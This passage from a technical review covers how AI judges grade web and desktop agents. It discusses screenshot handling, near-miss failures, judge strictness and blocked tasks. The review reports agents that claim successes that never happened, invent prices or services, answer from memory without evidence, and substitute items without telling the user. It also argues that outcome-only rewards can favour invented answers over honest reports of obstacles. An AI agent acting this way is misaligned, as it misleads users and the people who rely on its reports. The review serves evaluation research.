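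The transcripts contain clues to the failures. Advani trained simple classifiers on the words and word pairs in labeled tau2-bench runs, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on unseen tasks. The AUROC dropped to about 0.7 when the classifiers were trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse. A developer who trains an agent on thousands of websites would therefore probably need labeled failures from many kinds of site.

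### Hiding the agent's words from the judge

Hiding the agent's text from the judge has proved useful in training. In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained desktop and phone agents with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge. The judge received the request and every screenshot but none of the agent's responses, because these might report a success that never happened. To test this choice, they labeled a sample of runs by hand and compared several versions of the judge.

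| What the judge saw | Successful runs passed (of 47) | Failed runs passed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 19 | 21 | 47.5% | 40.4% |
| All screenshots | 29 | 25 | 53.7% | 61.7% |
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 35 | 44 | 44.3% | 74.5% |
| All screenshots, with a pass only if repeated verdicts agreed | 24 | 15 | 61.5% | 51.1% |

*The counts are the smallest whole numbers that fit the published percentages.*

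With the agent's responses hidden, the judge passed 25 failed runs instead of 44, and 29 successful runs instead of 35. It made fewer errors overall, and an agent trained on its verdicts did slightly better. The sample was small, but a drop of 19 false successes on the same runs is large. The screenshots also mattered much more than in OSReward. With no text to read, the judge passed 10 more successful runs when it saw the whole run instead of only the final screen.

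Sun and colleagues instead recommend keeping the full text. The difference may come from how much of the run the judge was shown. In ZeroGUI's desktop tests, the agent could take at most 15 steps and the judge was shown every screen, so the pictures could largely replace the text. The OSReward judges were shown only the last five screens of much longer runs, so without the text they had almost no information about the earlier steps.

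Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a judge called WebJudge that reads the agent's actions and selected screenshots but neither its reasoning nor its final answer. They left these out partly because some agents, such as OpenAI's Operator, do not reveal their reasoning and others return no final answer. They had also noticed that final answers often contained invented information.

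Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge with He and colleagues' judge, which, unlike WebJudge, reads the agent's final answer. They used runs of five agents on 300 tasks on live websites. With GPT-4o as the model in both judges, He and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on 74% of the runs and WebJudge on 83%. Xue and colleagues say that invented answers were a main reason for the older judge's low agreement and frequently led it to pass failed runs. The older judge was instructed to believe statements about things that did not appear in the screenshots, which would make invented details especially hard to catch. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the answer, because WebJudge also sees the actions and a smaller selection of screenshots.

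Hiding the agent's answer from the judge causes a problem when the task is to give an answer. AndroidLab, the phone test used in ZeroGUI, has a category of tasks in which the agent must find information and report it. Such tasks are also common on live websites, such as the search for a five-star dentist in OpenWebRL. A judge that cannot see the answer can check only whether the right information appeared on the screen, so it would pass an agent that found the information but reported it wrongly.

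Lù and colleagues describe a similar error by a judge that could see how the run ended. The user asked for the driving time between an animal shelter and a park in Pittsburgh. The agent found the time but then reported that the task was impossible. The judge passed the run, noting that the time was on the screen. A judge that had not seen the final report could not have detected the failure.

The agent's reasoning is less essential to judges, but it has some value. Hiding it lowered the OSReward judges' accuracy by 1.8 points on average, and in Wang and colleagues' phone tests, including it slightly helped one judge. Reasoning can also reveal failures. On the hard OSReward runs, judges caught a larger share of the failures caused by bad planning, which often shows in the text, than of those caused by misreading the screen.

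As a compromise, OpenWebRL hides the agent's reasoning from the judge but keeps the actions and the final answer, and requires the judge to verify the answer. This protects against a false claim only when the screenshots show the relevant fact and the judge reads them correctly.

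## Judges that misread or invent what is on the screen

A verdict can be wrong about what was on the screen for three reasons. The agent may misread a page and the judge may miss the error, the judge may itself misread the page, or the judge may assume the page showed something because it was likely. The cause matters because a sharper screenshot can help a judge that misreads small text but won't stop a judge from guessing.

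### Misreadings and guesses

Judges miss an agent's misreading most easily when they can't see the page, as with the product in the "second row, second column" in Lù and colleagues' data.

Some misreadings are hard to notice even with the page in view. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to look up how an image-captioning model compared with others. The agent opened the right research paper, whose abstract reports a 2.8% gain in CIDEr, a standard captioning score, but it told the user the gain was 6.2%. The researchers' GPT-5.2-based judge, the Universal Verifier, caught the error by comparing the answer with the screenshots. A judge that checked only whether the agent had found the right paper would have passed the run.

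*Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes a judge that misread a screenshot of the media player VLC. The task was to switch VLC to full screen, and the last screenshot showed the playback controls. The judge took them as proof that the video was still in a window and failed the run, but the controls can also appear briefly over a fullscreen video. The judge did not check the window's size, which the test's programmed check compared with the size of the screen.

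Judges can also report a false success when they misread photos. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents have evidence for their answers, describes an agent that chose a family recreation area from its photos and said they showed a child playing in the sand. Human annotators found no support for this claim, but a Qwen3-VL-235B judge accepted it.

Judges sometimes describe events that the agent itself did not report. In Lù and colleagues' data, one user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and reported only that it had found it. The GPT-4o judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal, and marked the run as successful.

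People also fill gaps this way. In a task about UPS parcel shops, an agent listed plausible-sounding UPS services, and a human annotator at first gave it credit. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning and rechecking the screenshots, the annotator realized that none showed those services. Across the 106 runs in that part of the study, annotators changed 34 of their verdicts (17%) after seeing the judge's reasoning, 31 of them from success to failure. In some of these cases, the judge's reasoning may have persuaded annotators to change a verdict that was not mistaken.

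Errors like this may also have affected the labels used to test judges. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' annotators had labeled successful, and rejected eight. In one, the user wanted the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. The sample is small, and the expert used different guidelines from the annotators.

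### How a judge loses the decisive detail

A web run can produce dozens of screenshots, and Rosset and colleagues give 47 as a typical number. If a developer puts them all in one prompt, the judge has to find the one or two that matter among many similar pages and then read a price or date on them. Rosset and colleagues argue that this gets harder as runs get longer.

Keeping only the last few screenshots shortens the prompt but can remove the decisive one. In one example, the user wanted the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health, bought on Amazon. A model rated how relevant each of the 14 screenshots was to each part of the request. It rated the tenth most relevant to the magazine's recommendation and the last most relevant to the purchase. It rated the final three irrelevant to the recommendation. A judge that saw only those three could confirm that the agent had chosen a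 face wash on Amazon, but not that it was the recommended one.

The same problem can make a judge reject a success. In a phone run from Wang and colleagues' study, the agent created the requested folder and then moved to another location, so judges that relied on the final screenshot missed the folder. *WindowsWorld* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-Plus made both kinds of error when judging desktop tasks. It passed some steps because the list of actions suggested success while another window covered the real result. It failed others because the agent minimized or switched the window after reaching the right state.

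Developers can fit more screenshots into a prompt by shrinking them, but small text then becomes unreadable. An image with 1/64 of its original pixels is an eighth as wide and as tall, so its letters shrink from, say, 40 pixels high to 5. The judge may still recognize a product page from its layout without being able to read the price.

A screenshot also normally shows only the part of the page that fits in the window. If the agent never scrolled down to the delivery cost, no screenshot contains it. The accessibility tree may include such text, but some facts, such as whether a file was saved, may appear in neither the screenshots nor the tree.

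### Tests of what the judge sees

Lù and colleagues gave their GPT-4o mini judge the final page as a screenshot, as an accessibility tree, as both or not at all.

| Final page shown as | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

Lù and colleagues conclude that the extra information distracted the judge, because precision was lower with both the screenshot and the tree than with the screenshot alone. But recall was higher with both. Rosset and colleagues counted 27% of the runs in the collection as successes. At that rate, the judge would pass about 16% of the failed runs with the screenshot alone, 20% with the tree alone and 19% with both. Adding the tree may therefore have made the judge more lenient without making it worse at reading the page.

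The screenshot's advantage in precision doesn't hold for every model either. GPT-4o was 1.7 points more precise with the tree than with the screenshot, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL the difference was less than a point. All four models had higher recall with the tree. Even on the picture-based tasks of VisualWebArena, only Claude was more precise with the screenshot. Perhaps the picture that mattered was often on an earlier page, or these older models were poor at reading it.

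Wang and colleagues tested the trade-off between the number of screenshots and their sharpness on their phone runs.

| Maximum number of screenshots | Share of original pixels | Accuracy, GPT-5-mini | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/4 | 91.2% | 86.5% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 90.6% | 85.6% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 86.6% | 82.3% |

The paper describes the three settings as roughly equal in cost and concludes that fewer, sharper screenshots work better. However, only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots. For the rest, raising the limit from 48 to 192 added no screenshots and only made the same images blurrier. The four-point drop for GPT-5-mini therefore comes almost entirely from lost detail, and the test provides little evidence on whether a large number of screenshots confuses a judge.

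The two settings also took equal compute only in runs long enough to reach the limits. In a run with 20 screens, the sharp setting gives the judge as many pixels as four full screenshots, and the coarse setting gives it about a third of one. The sharp images are still the better choice, but they take more compute in shorter runs.

On phone tasks, a judge can be accurate with fairly few screenshots. GPT-5-mini still reached 89.6% accuracy when it saw at most eight per run, although 62% of the runs had more than eight. When Wang and colleagues chose the eight around informative actions, such as typing or switching apps, instead of spacing them evenly, accuracy was almost the same, at 89.3%. Adding a text description of the screen's elements to three full-size screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point for either model. These results may not apply to long web runs, where the important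 detail may be on only one of many pages.

Newer models still make mistakes on phone recordings. *MobileGym* (2026) checked by hand how Qwen3.6-Plus had judged 118 runs on a real phone. It had passed eight failed runs and rejected four successful ones. GPT-5.4 judged the same recordings and also made 12 errors. Half the runs came from an agent before training and half from the same agent afterward. Both judges made more errors on the trained agent's runs (seven against five for Qwen3.6-Plus, and nine against three for GPT-5.4). The paper suggests that the trained agent's more complex runs contain more statements that can mislead a judge, though the numbers are small.

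Having the judge read each screenshot separately produced a larger gain. In EVIDENT, Qwen3-VL-235B first wrote down the text of each screenshot and notes on icons, colors and photos, then judged the run from what it had written. Nam and colleagues compared this with giving the same model the images directly, measuring how often its judgments agreed with human labels.

| What the judge received | Runs of 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
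|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on every screenshot | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, shrunk | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Screenshots in groups of eight, with text from earlier ones | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Screenshots in groups of eight | 63% | 58% | 58% |

Direct viewing did poorly even on the shortest runs, so the number of screenshots can't be the only cause. The judge had to choose among four outcomes, which depended on exact details such as prices and schedules. That is harder than deciding whether a phone task passed or failed, and probably explains part of the gap between these figures and Wang and colleagues' results.

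The judge can't recover anything the notes leave out. In one case, an agent recommended a piece of furniture and correctly described the round top and slim legs shown in its photo. The notes omitted those details, and all three judge models that Nam and colleagues tried wrongly judged the answer unsupported.

### Comparing a claim with the evidence

A judge also needs a rule for claims that the screenshots neither confirm nor contradict. Rosset and colleagues distinguish five situations and count two of them as success.

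| Category | What the judge finds | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The screenshots show the opposite of the claim | A booking calendar is visible, but the agent says there is no booking system | Failure |
| Fabrication | Nothing supports the claim | The agent gives a price that appears in no screenshot | Failure |
| Omission | The agent didn't look everywhere it needed to | Asked for the top hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference, it checks only one of the two divisions | Failure |
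| Supported inference from absence | Nothing on any page shows the thing, and it isn't commonly known to exist | No page offers booking, so the agent reports that online booking is unavailable | Success |
| Visual confirmation without explicit statement | The screenshots confirm something the agent left unsaid | The user wants female cardiologists, and the photos appear to show women | Success |

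The 6.2% figure is a contradiction. The UPS services would count as a fabrication even if the shops offered them, because the agent had no evidence that they did.

It is harder to tell an omission from a well-supported conclusion that something is absent. In both cases the screenshots don't show the thing, and the judge has to decide whether it is likely to exist elsewhere. That decision depends on background knowledge, which also leads judges to guess. The cardiologist example has a similar problem, since a judge that infers gender from a photo is guessing too.

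Judges can disagree about whether an agent has checked enough to report that something is absent. In one run in EVIDENT, a user asked whether any storm warnings were active for Oklahoma City. The agent used the weather site's search box and answered that there were none. A human annotator and GPT-5.4 mini accepted the answer, but Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed the run because the agent hadn't opened the city's alerts page.

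Rosset and colleagues warn that showing a judge the screenshots can hide a fabrication, because the judge may find support in them for a claim that the agent made without any basis. The Universal Verifier therefore scores each run both with and without screenshots and looks for differences.

### Plausible answers without evidence

An agent can give a plausible answer without looking it up, and a judge that reads only the answer may well pass it. Nam and colleagues measured how often this happens on 220 live-web tasks, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. For each task, people listed the facts an agent would have to see to justify an answer. When the task was to find furniture for occasional guests in a tiny apartment, for example, the agent had to see that the item could serve as a bed and wouldn't dominate the room.

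The Qwen3-VL-235B judge then decided whether the answer seemed to complete the task, whether the agent had seen all the required facts, and whether the screenshots supported the answer's main claims. The three commercial agents, which Nam and colleagues ran in May 2026, often gave answers without enough evidence.

| Agent | Seemed to complete the task | Required facts not all seen | Facts seen, but answer went beyond them | Fully supported |
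|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 28 | 48 | 107 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 64 | 33 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 134 | 25 | 32 | 77 |

*Numbers of tasks out of 220, calculated from the published percentages. The last three columns add up to the first.*

Full support was missing from 42% of Gemini's seemingly successful answers, 43% of GPT-5.4's and 58% of Claude's. Three annotators reviewed 27 Gemini runs in which the judge had found required facts missing, and all three agreed with the judge on 25. They didn't review other runs for this purpose, so the result can't show how many such cases the judge missed.

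In one run, a user with a background in finance wanted a data analytics course on Coursera that started from the basics. The agent waited on the homepage, opened no course, and recommended Google's certificate with a detailed description of its curriculum. The homepage showed the course's title and provider but nothing about its curriculum or whether it suited beginners. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, at first made a similar mistake by taking the title as proof that the course description or curriculum covered data analytics, and the researchers had to correct this.

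The recommendation may still have been good advice. A lack of evidence doesn't make an answer false, so the table doesn't give a false positive rate. The standard is also strict, because a reason for a recommendation counts as unsupported unless the page states it explicitly, even if most people would consider it obvious. But an agent that answers from memory will be wrong when a price or schedule has changed, and a judge that sees only a plausible answer can't detect the error.

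Telling Gemini not to rely on its own knowledge raised the fully supported share of its apparent successes from 64% to 68% in English and from 56% to 70% in Korean. But Gemini also completed fewer tasks, so the total number of fully supported answers fell in both languages.

### Why judges do well on EVIDENT

On a sample of 126 runs, judges based on GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with human labels 88%, 91% and 92% of the time, respectively. To count as agreeing, a judge had to choose the same one of four outcomes as the human annotators, which is harder than agreeing on pass or fail. Agreement was 83% to 86% on tasks that depended on pictures, icons or layout, and 90% to 95% on the others.

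The setting makes the judge's work easier. The judge has a list, written by people, of what the agent should have checked, so it doesn't have to work this out from the request. The lists are also fairly clear. When two annotators wrote them independently for 50 tasks, they required the same evidence in 48. The separate notes on each screenshot help too, since agreement was much lower when the same Qwen model looked at the images directly.

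The question is also narrower than the one a judge faces in training, because it concerns only what the recording shows. The human annotators applied the same criteria to the same recording, which may not show whether the answer is true or whether an action took effect on the website. Judges and people almost always agreed on whether an answer seemed to complete the task, but their agreement is not evidence that the answer was correct.

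In large-scale training, lists of required evidence would have the same problem as programmed checks. People can't write one for every task, and a model that writes them may miss requirements or invent them.

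## Wrong items, half-met requests and runs that stop too early

An agent can read every page correctly, make no false claims and still fail. It may pick the second-cheapest product when the user asked for the cheapest, ignore a requested date, or stop one click before the end. These failures are hard to judge because almost everything in the recording is right.

### How a nearly correct run fails

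Rosset and colleagues describe a run in which the user wanted the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 from 2019 or later within 200 miles. The request has five conditions: model, certification, year, distance and lowest price. If an agent meets each condition 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all five in 59% of runs (0.9⁵). With ten conditions, it meets all of them in 35%.

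By the same arithmetic, about 33 out of 100 runs miss exactly one condition and 8 miss more than one, so four-fifths of the failed runs meet four of the five conditions. Real mistakes are not independent, since an agent that misunderstands a page can miss several conditions at once. But when an agent is fairly good at each part of a task, a large share of its failures will be near misses, and a judge that goes by its overall impression will pass many of them.

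The Porsche run was one of these. The agent, a small Microsoft model called Fara-7B, set the right filters for certification, year and distance, and sorted the results by price from low to high. It then chose the wrong car, although a cheaper one was visible in the filtered results. The filters met most of the request, but the price condition depended on which listing the agent picked.

In the cereal run that Lù and colleagues describe, the agent added the right item to the cart but stopped before placing an order. The judge still counted the run as a successful purchase.

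An agent can also stop too early when the task is to find information. In another of Rosset and colleagues' examples, the user wanted the names of neighborhood maps for Brooklyn. The agent opened the correct page of the MTA, New York's transit authority, and extracted the names, but left them out of its final answer. A judge that reads the agent's intermediate text would find every name there, even though the user never received them.

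Other runs meet only part of a condition. Xue and colleagues asked Operator, OpenAI's web agent of early 2025, to browse used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012. It set the filter to 2001 to 2012, so the list included cars that were too old. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a test of web agents with eight recent models, describes an agent that filtered for the category "Gadget" when the task required "Electronics", and others whose chosen flights did not match the requested price, date or currency.

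Sometimes the agent applies a condition to the wrong thing. In an example from Rosset and colleagues' data, a user wanted weekly house cleaning. The agent selected a weekly filter on one platform but then recommended a cleaner from a different source, with no evidence that this cleaner offered weekly visits.

These failures overlap. A car that isn't the cheapest is both a wrong item and an unmet condition, and an agent may choose it because it stopped before comparing prices. But a judge has to look in a different place to find each failure. It must compare prices in the list of results to catch the wrong Porsche, read the filter to catch the wrong years, and notice that a page is missing to catch the unfinished purchase.

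### Why judges and people pass these runs

The last page of such a run often looks right. The cart contains the correct cereal, and the search page shows a list of Porsches sorted by price. A judge can match almost all the words of the request to something on the page.

A skipped step usually leaves no sign in the recording. If a button fails, the page may show an error, but if the agent never presses it, the recording just ends. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on GPT-5.5 that was asked for a February sales report, entered the dates and stopped without running the report. The form was filled in correctly, so to notice the failure, a judge would have to know that this shop software shows a report only after another click, and check whether the agent made that click.

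The length of a run is little help in telling whether the agent stopped too early. *WebArena-Pro* points out that a short run may mean that the agent gave up early or that it looked up a simple fact quickly.

A methodical workflow is also persuasive to a judge. Runs that begin by setting the right filters in a sensible order probably succeed more often than others, but a judge that infers success from this will be wrong about a near miss, in which the agent does most of the work well and makes its mistake at the end. In another example from Rosset and colleagues, the user wanted the net worth of whichever member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys had the longest last name. The agent used the right method but chose Timberlake, which has ten letters, instead of Kirkpatrick, which has eleven.

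Sun and colleagues divide the runs that judges wrongly passed in OSReward into incomplete tasks, wrong actions that look plausible in the record, and errors that don't appear in the final screens or the agent's closing text. Because incomplete tasks caused most of the judges' errors, the researchers suggest that explicitly telling a judge to check that the task is complete may help more than adding votes from other judges. They did not test this.

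Human annotators make the same mistakes. In Rosset and colleagues' study, they changed 31 verdicts from success to failure after reading the Universal Verifier's reasons. One annotator, who had at first given too much credit to the Porsche, map and house-cleaning runs, said the exercise had taught them to be cautious about "rewarding plausibility over verified completion".

Most of the initial disagreements were over runs that the annotators passed and the Universal Verifier rejected. The verifier rejected 62% of the runs that the annotators initially labeled successful, and 35% of those they still considered successful after reading its reasons. Two annotators judging the same run agreed about 80% of the time before reading the reasons and 83% afterward. Agreement might have risen more if the reasons had only exposed clear mistakes. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably about how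 complete a run must be to count as successful.

### How common these failures are

Xue and colleagues sorted the failures of Operator on Online-Mind2Web, their set of 300 tasks on live websites. In 57.7% of the failures, the agent applied the wrong filter or sort order, or omitted one that was needed. Another 19.6% were navigation errors. The remaining 23% were misunderstood tasks, incomplete steps (such as filling in a form without pressing "Submit") and other errors.

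Operator had particular trouble with numbers and times. It overlooked ranges or set the wrong ones, and in one task it failed to set a slider to the requested flight arrival time. The other agents, which used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more often neglected requirements altogether. They tended to type the whole request into a search box, and they stopped early or repeated themselves when something unexpected happened.

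The high share of filter errors is partly due to the test. Many of its tasks ask the agent to browse or display a filtered list, so a wrong filter is enough to fail. A test in which agents mostly fill in forms would produce a different mix of errors.

The 2026 counts come from newer agents, mostly on copies of websites. Gan and colleagues reviewed 102 failed runs of a GPT-5.5 agent on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. The agent could take at most 25 actions and received written guidance for most tasks. For each run, they recorded the first error that seriously reduced its chance of success.

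| First serious error | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Scrolled up and down without finding anything new | 32 |
| Used up its actions before reaching the necessary page | 13 |
| Answered before it had the evidence or confirmation | 13 |
| Wrote an invalid command | 9 |
| Left out a required entry, save or submit step | 8 |
| Repeated the same action | 7 |
| Chose a similar but wrong item, person, date or number | 6 |
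| Other | 14 |

Early answers, unfinished forms and wrong choices account for 27 of the 102 failures. Their share is probably higher among the runs that a judge would see in training, because at least 40 of the 102 failed runs used up all 25 actions, and a system like the one Yang and colleagues built gives such runs a score of zero without consulting the judge. Even those 40 runs had completed an average of 56% of their task's subgoals at their best point.

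*WebNavigator* (2026) found a higher share of late failures with an agent that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro and looks up the page it needs in a graph of the site. In 58.7% of its failed WebArena runs, the agent reached the right page and then missed a condition, gave a wrong or badly formatted answer, or misjudged whether it had finished. The agent had help with navigation, so a larger share of its failures came afterward. In *WebXSkill* (2026), which gives agents reusable sequences of web actions, the most common failure was also a late one, a correct workflow followed by a wrong final answer.

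The pattern changes when a task requires information from several pages. *GTA* (2026) examined 100 such tasks that had failed, and in 90% the agent had not reached every page it needed. Some agents answered after finding only part of the evidence, especially when they had to add up or compare numbers. If the task is to find the lowest of three prices, for example, an answer based on only one of them can still look complete.

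On live websites, many of an agent's failures have causes unrelated to its skill. Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed runs from different stages of their agent's training and found that 51 failed because of access problems, such as pages that did not load. Of the other 49, 27 failed because the agent planned poorly, lost track of conditions or lacked knowledge.

Rosset and colleagues counted every error in a run instead of only the first or main one. Their category of selection errors covers wrong items, silent substitutions and unmet conditions. On Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B averaged 0.72 selection errors per run, and an agent based on GPT-5 averaged 0.33. The Universal Verifier identified the errors, so its own mistakes affect the counts. Awadallah and colleagues use the same list of error types to analyze the runs behind their Fara-1.5 agents.

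These figures count mistakes by agents and do not measure how often a judge would miss each one. But they show that stronger models still produce near misses, so a judge cannot rely on failures being obvious.

### WebJudge lists the conditions first

Making a judge list the request's conditions before it looks at the run can help stop it from relying on its overall impression. In its first step, WebJudge, from Xue and colleagues, reads only the request and lists the "key points", the conditions and steps that the user explicitly stated. Its instructions forbid it to infer others. For the Mercedes request, the key points would include the make, the model years and sorting by highest price.

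WebJudge then describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. It keeps those rated 3 or higher. Finally, it compares the key points with these screenshots and the list of actions, and labels the run a success or a failure.

The instructions for the last step require filters to match the request exactly. A filter of 2001 to 2012 fails when the user asked for 2004 to 2012, and a filter for "2 or more" bedrooms fails when the user wanted exactly two. When a request includes words such as "cheapest" or "newest", the agent must use the site's sorting function, and typing all the conditions into the search box does not count.

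These rules make sense when the user wants a list. One task asks for used Audis made before 2015, sorted by lowest price. Filtering for 2000 to 2014 returns only cars that meet the condition, but it hides the oldest ones, which may well be the cheapest. The rules make less sense when the user wants one product. If someone asks for a lamp under $50 and the agent filters for lamps under $25, a $20 lamp still satisfies the request, but the run would fail under WebJudge's instructions.

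A correct filter also does not prove that the agent succeeded. In the Porsche run, the agent had sorted by price, so a judge that treated sorting as proof of "cheapest" would have passed the run. WebJudge does not read the agent's final answer, so it could not have detected that the answer lacked the map names.

Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on the runs that Lù and colleagues had labeled. The table below compares WebJudge with the best judge in the original study. It scales the results to 100 runs with 27 successes, which is roughly the success rate in that collection.

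| Judge | Precision | Recall | Successful runs passed (of 27) | Failed runs passed (of 73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 22 | 10 |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o | 73.7% | 71.2% | 19 | 7 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% | 13 | 3 |

*The last two columns are calculated from precision and recall.*

With the same model, WebJudge passed fewer failed runs and fewer successful ones. Replacing GPT-4o with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, lowered both numbers more than that. On the harder ServiceNow tasks, the o4-mini version passed only 17% of the successful runs.

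Checking a list can make a judge stricter even if it is careful about each item. If a judge marks met conditions as unmet 5% of the time, a successful run with five conditions passes 77% of the time, and one with ten passes 60% of the time. This could explain some of the low recall on long tasks. The version of the prompt that Xue and colleagues used in this test also left out two exceptions in the original, one for correct searches that return no results and one for pages that already show every item.

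WebJudge was less strict in tests by Rosset and colleagues. With o4-mini, it passed 22% of the failures in one set of Fara-7B runs and 40% in the set that includes the Porsche and map runs. The second set uses labels that annotators gave after reading the Universal Verifier's reasons, so near misses they had originally overlooked count against WebJudge. This makes the comparison favor the Universal Verifier, but the results show that a judge with a list of conditions can still pass many failures.

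### How strict a judge should be

Whether a near miss is a failure depends on what the user would accept, and users rarely state that in the request. Andrade and colleagues give the example of adding "the least expensive opaque phone case" to a cart. The judge has to decide how opaque the case must be and whether the agent must sort the whole catalog to confirm that the case is the cheapest.

Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that this user cares mainly about the purpose of the request, so a user who asks for a table through the booking site Resy would usually accept the same table through OpenTable, or a price reported as $6 instead of $5.95. The user would not accept an invented fact or an unrequested warranty in the cart.

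The objection is that people often name a site or a number for a reason. A diner may have credit with Resy, and a shopper with a $5.95 limit cannot treat $6 as equivalent. Rosset and colleagues partly allow for this. Their list of errors includes switching to another source or replacing an unavailable product without telling the user. But they count a run as successful if the agent meets an obstacle on one site and gets the correct result from another. An agent that reports the change at least gives the user a chance to object.

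A judge can also be too strict because it adds requirements. Rosset and colleagues found this in earlier versions of their judge, which wrote a marking scheme for each task. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. The scheme also included points for the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent got 5 of 9 points and failed. Without the three added requirements, it would have got 5 of 6, above the usual pass threshold of 80%.

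Sometimes the old scoring scheme had other problems besides invented requirements. In a task about a hotel in Jakarta and the nearest coffee shop, the run scored 2 of 8 points under the old scheme, which included two invented requirements, the total price and the hotel's street address. Removing them would have raised the score only to 2 of 4, still a failure. The run got full marks under the new scheme only because it also received credit for finding the right hotel, which the old scheme had not given.

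Requirements that are too loose cause the opposite error. If the user asks how many people work remotely, a scheme that accepts the number of remote job advertisements will pass a wrong answer. Rosset and colleagues had an AI agent revise the judge's instructions, and the agent added a rule against such substitutions. In the same revision, it added the question of whether a reasonable user would find the result useful, which corrected more than ten wrong rejections over minor points.

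Judges also reject runs because of how the agent reached the goal. Sun and colleagues describe judges that penalized an unexpected route, treated a detour as a failure, or rejected a run because the last screen did not visibly confirm success. The first two are clear errors if the user cares only about the result. The third is harder to classify, because a judge that requires visible confirmation will reject some successful runs but also catch agents that never pressed the final button.

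Someone still has to decide what a programmed check will count as success. One WebArena task is to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. Its check accepts only the words "Acadia National Park" and, as Lù and colleagues point out, rejects a full sentence with the same answer. Gan and colleagues found that such checks had rejected 47 successful runs across four versions of their GPT-5.5 agent. The rejected runs made up between 16% and 25% of each version's real successes. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the same problem on OSWorld-Verified, a revised set of desktop tasks, where the checks rejected good runs mainly because a task had several valid solutions or an ambiguous description. Reviewers in that study found no failed runs among those the checks had passed.

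Two runs that end on the same page can get opposite verdicts, depending on the standard. The agent in the cereal run worked on a copy of a shop, where an order costs nothing, so stopping at the cart was a failure. The user in the face-wash task also asked for a purchase, but on Amazon. Rosset and colleagues' marking scheme required the agent to go up to the point of payment but no further, because it did not have permission to spend the user's money. If the user had given permission, stopping there would have been a failure. A judge that receives only the request and the recording cannot reliably determine which rule applies, so the developer has to state it in the judge's instructions.

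## Blocked tasks and websites that change

An agent can also fail without making a mistake, because the task can't be completed on the website. The site may require a login that the user did not provide, or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. The product may be out of stock, the business may have closed, or there may be no search result that meets every condition. These blocked tasks are common on live websites, where access problems caused about half of the failures that Yang and colleagues examined.

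Live websites also change, so a task may become impossible within a few months, or a correct answer may become wrong within a day. A judge may need information about what the site allowed at the time, which the recording doesn't always show.

### What an agent can do at an obstacle

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a particular kettle to the cart at a particular shop, but the kettle is sold out. The table lists what the agent might do and how the Universal Verifier from Rosset and colleagues should grade it. The verifier gives each run a process score for how well the agent worked and an outcome score for whether the user's goal was achieved.

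| What the agent does | In the kettle task | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the obstacle | Says that the kettle is sold out and stops | Full credit | Failure |
| Finds a legitimate alternative | Puts the same kettle from another shop in a cart and says so | Success | Success |
| Gives up too early | Stops after one failed search | Loses points | Failure |
| Substitutes something | Adds a similar kettle without mentioning the change | Loses points | Failure |
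| Invents an answer | Says that the kettle is in the cart | Loses points | Failure |

*The verdicts follow the rules of Rosset and colleagues. The kettle is an invented example.*

By these rules, the two scores differ only when the agent honestly reports an obstacle. A judge that gives only an outcome verdict scores this agent the same as one that invents an answer. Training on such verdicts may even favor invention, because judges sometimes accept a false claim but have little reason to pass an admitted failure. If a judge passes 10% of invented answers and no admitted failures, inventing an answer earns an average reward of 0.1 and honest reporting earns 0.

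The correct outcome verdict also depends on the exact request. Awadallah and colleagues describe a run in which the user asked the agent to reserve a room through Orbitz at the Legoland Hotel in Carlsbad, California, from October 30 to November 2, and to say so if there were no rooms. The agent, a nine-billion-parameter version of Fara-1.5, entered the hotel and dates, found a sold-out notice and reported it. It got full marks for process and a pass for outcome. Without the instruction to report a lack of rooms, the same 16 steps would have counted as an outcome failure, since the user still had no room.

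### How the process score treats obstacles

The process score is the share of available points that a run earns on the criteria that apply in the verifier's marking scheme. The pass mark is 0.8. When an agent does not achieve something, the cause determines whether it loses points.

| Uncontrollable causes (no deduction) | Controllable causes (deduction) |
|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs, login walls without credentials, and other platform problems | Choosing the wrong product, place, person or service |
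| A discontinued product, closed business or unavailable service | Reasoning errors |
| Nothing in stock, or no reservations on the requested date | Invented information, or claims of success without evidence |
| No search results that meet every condition | Giving up after a single failed attempt |
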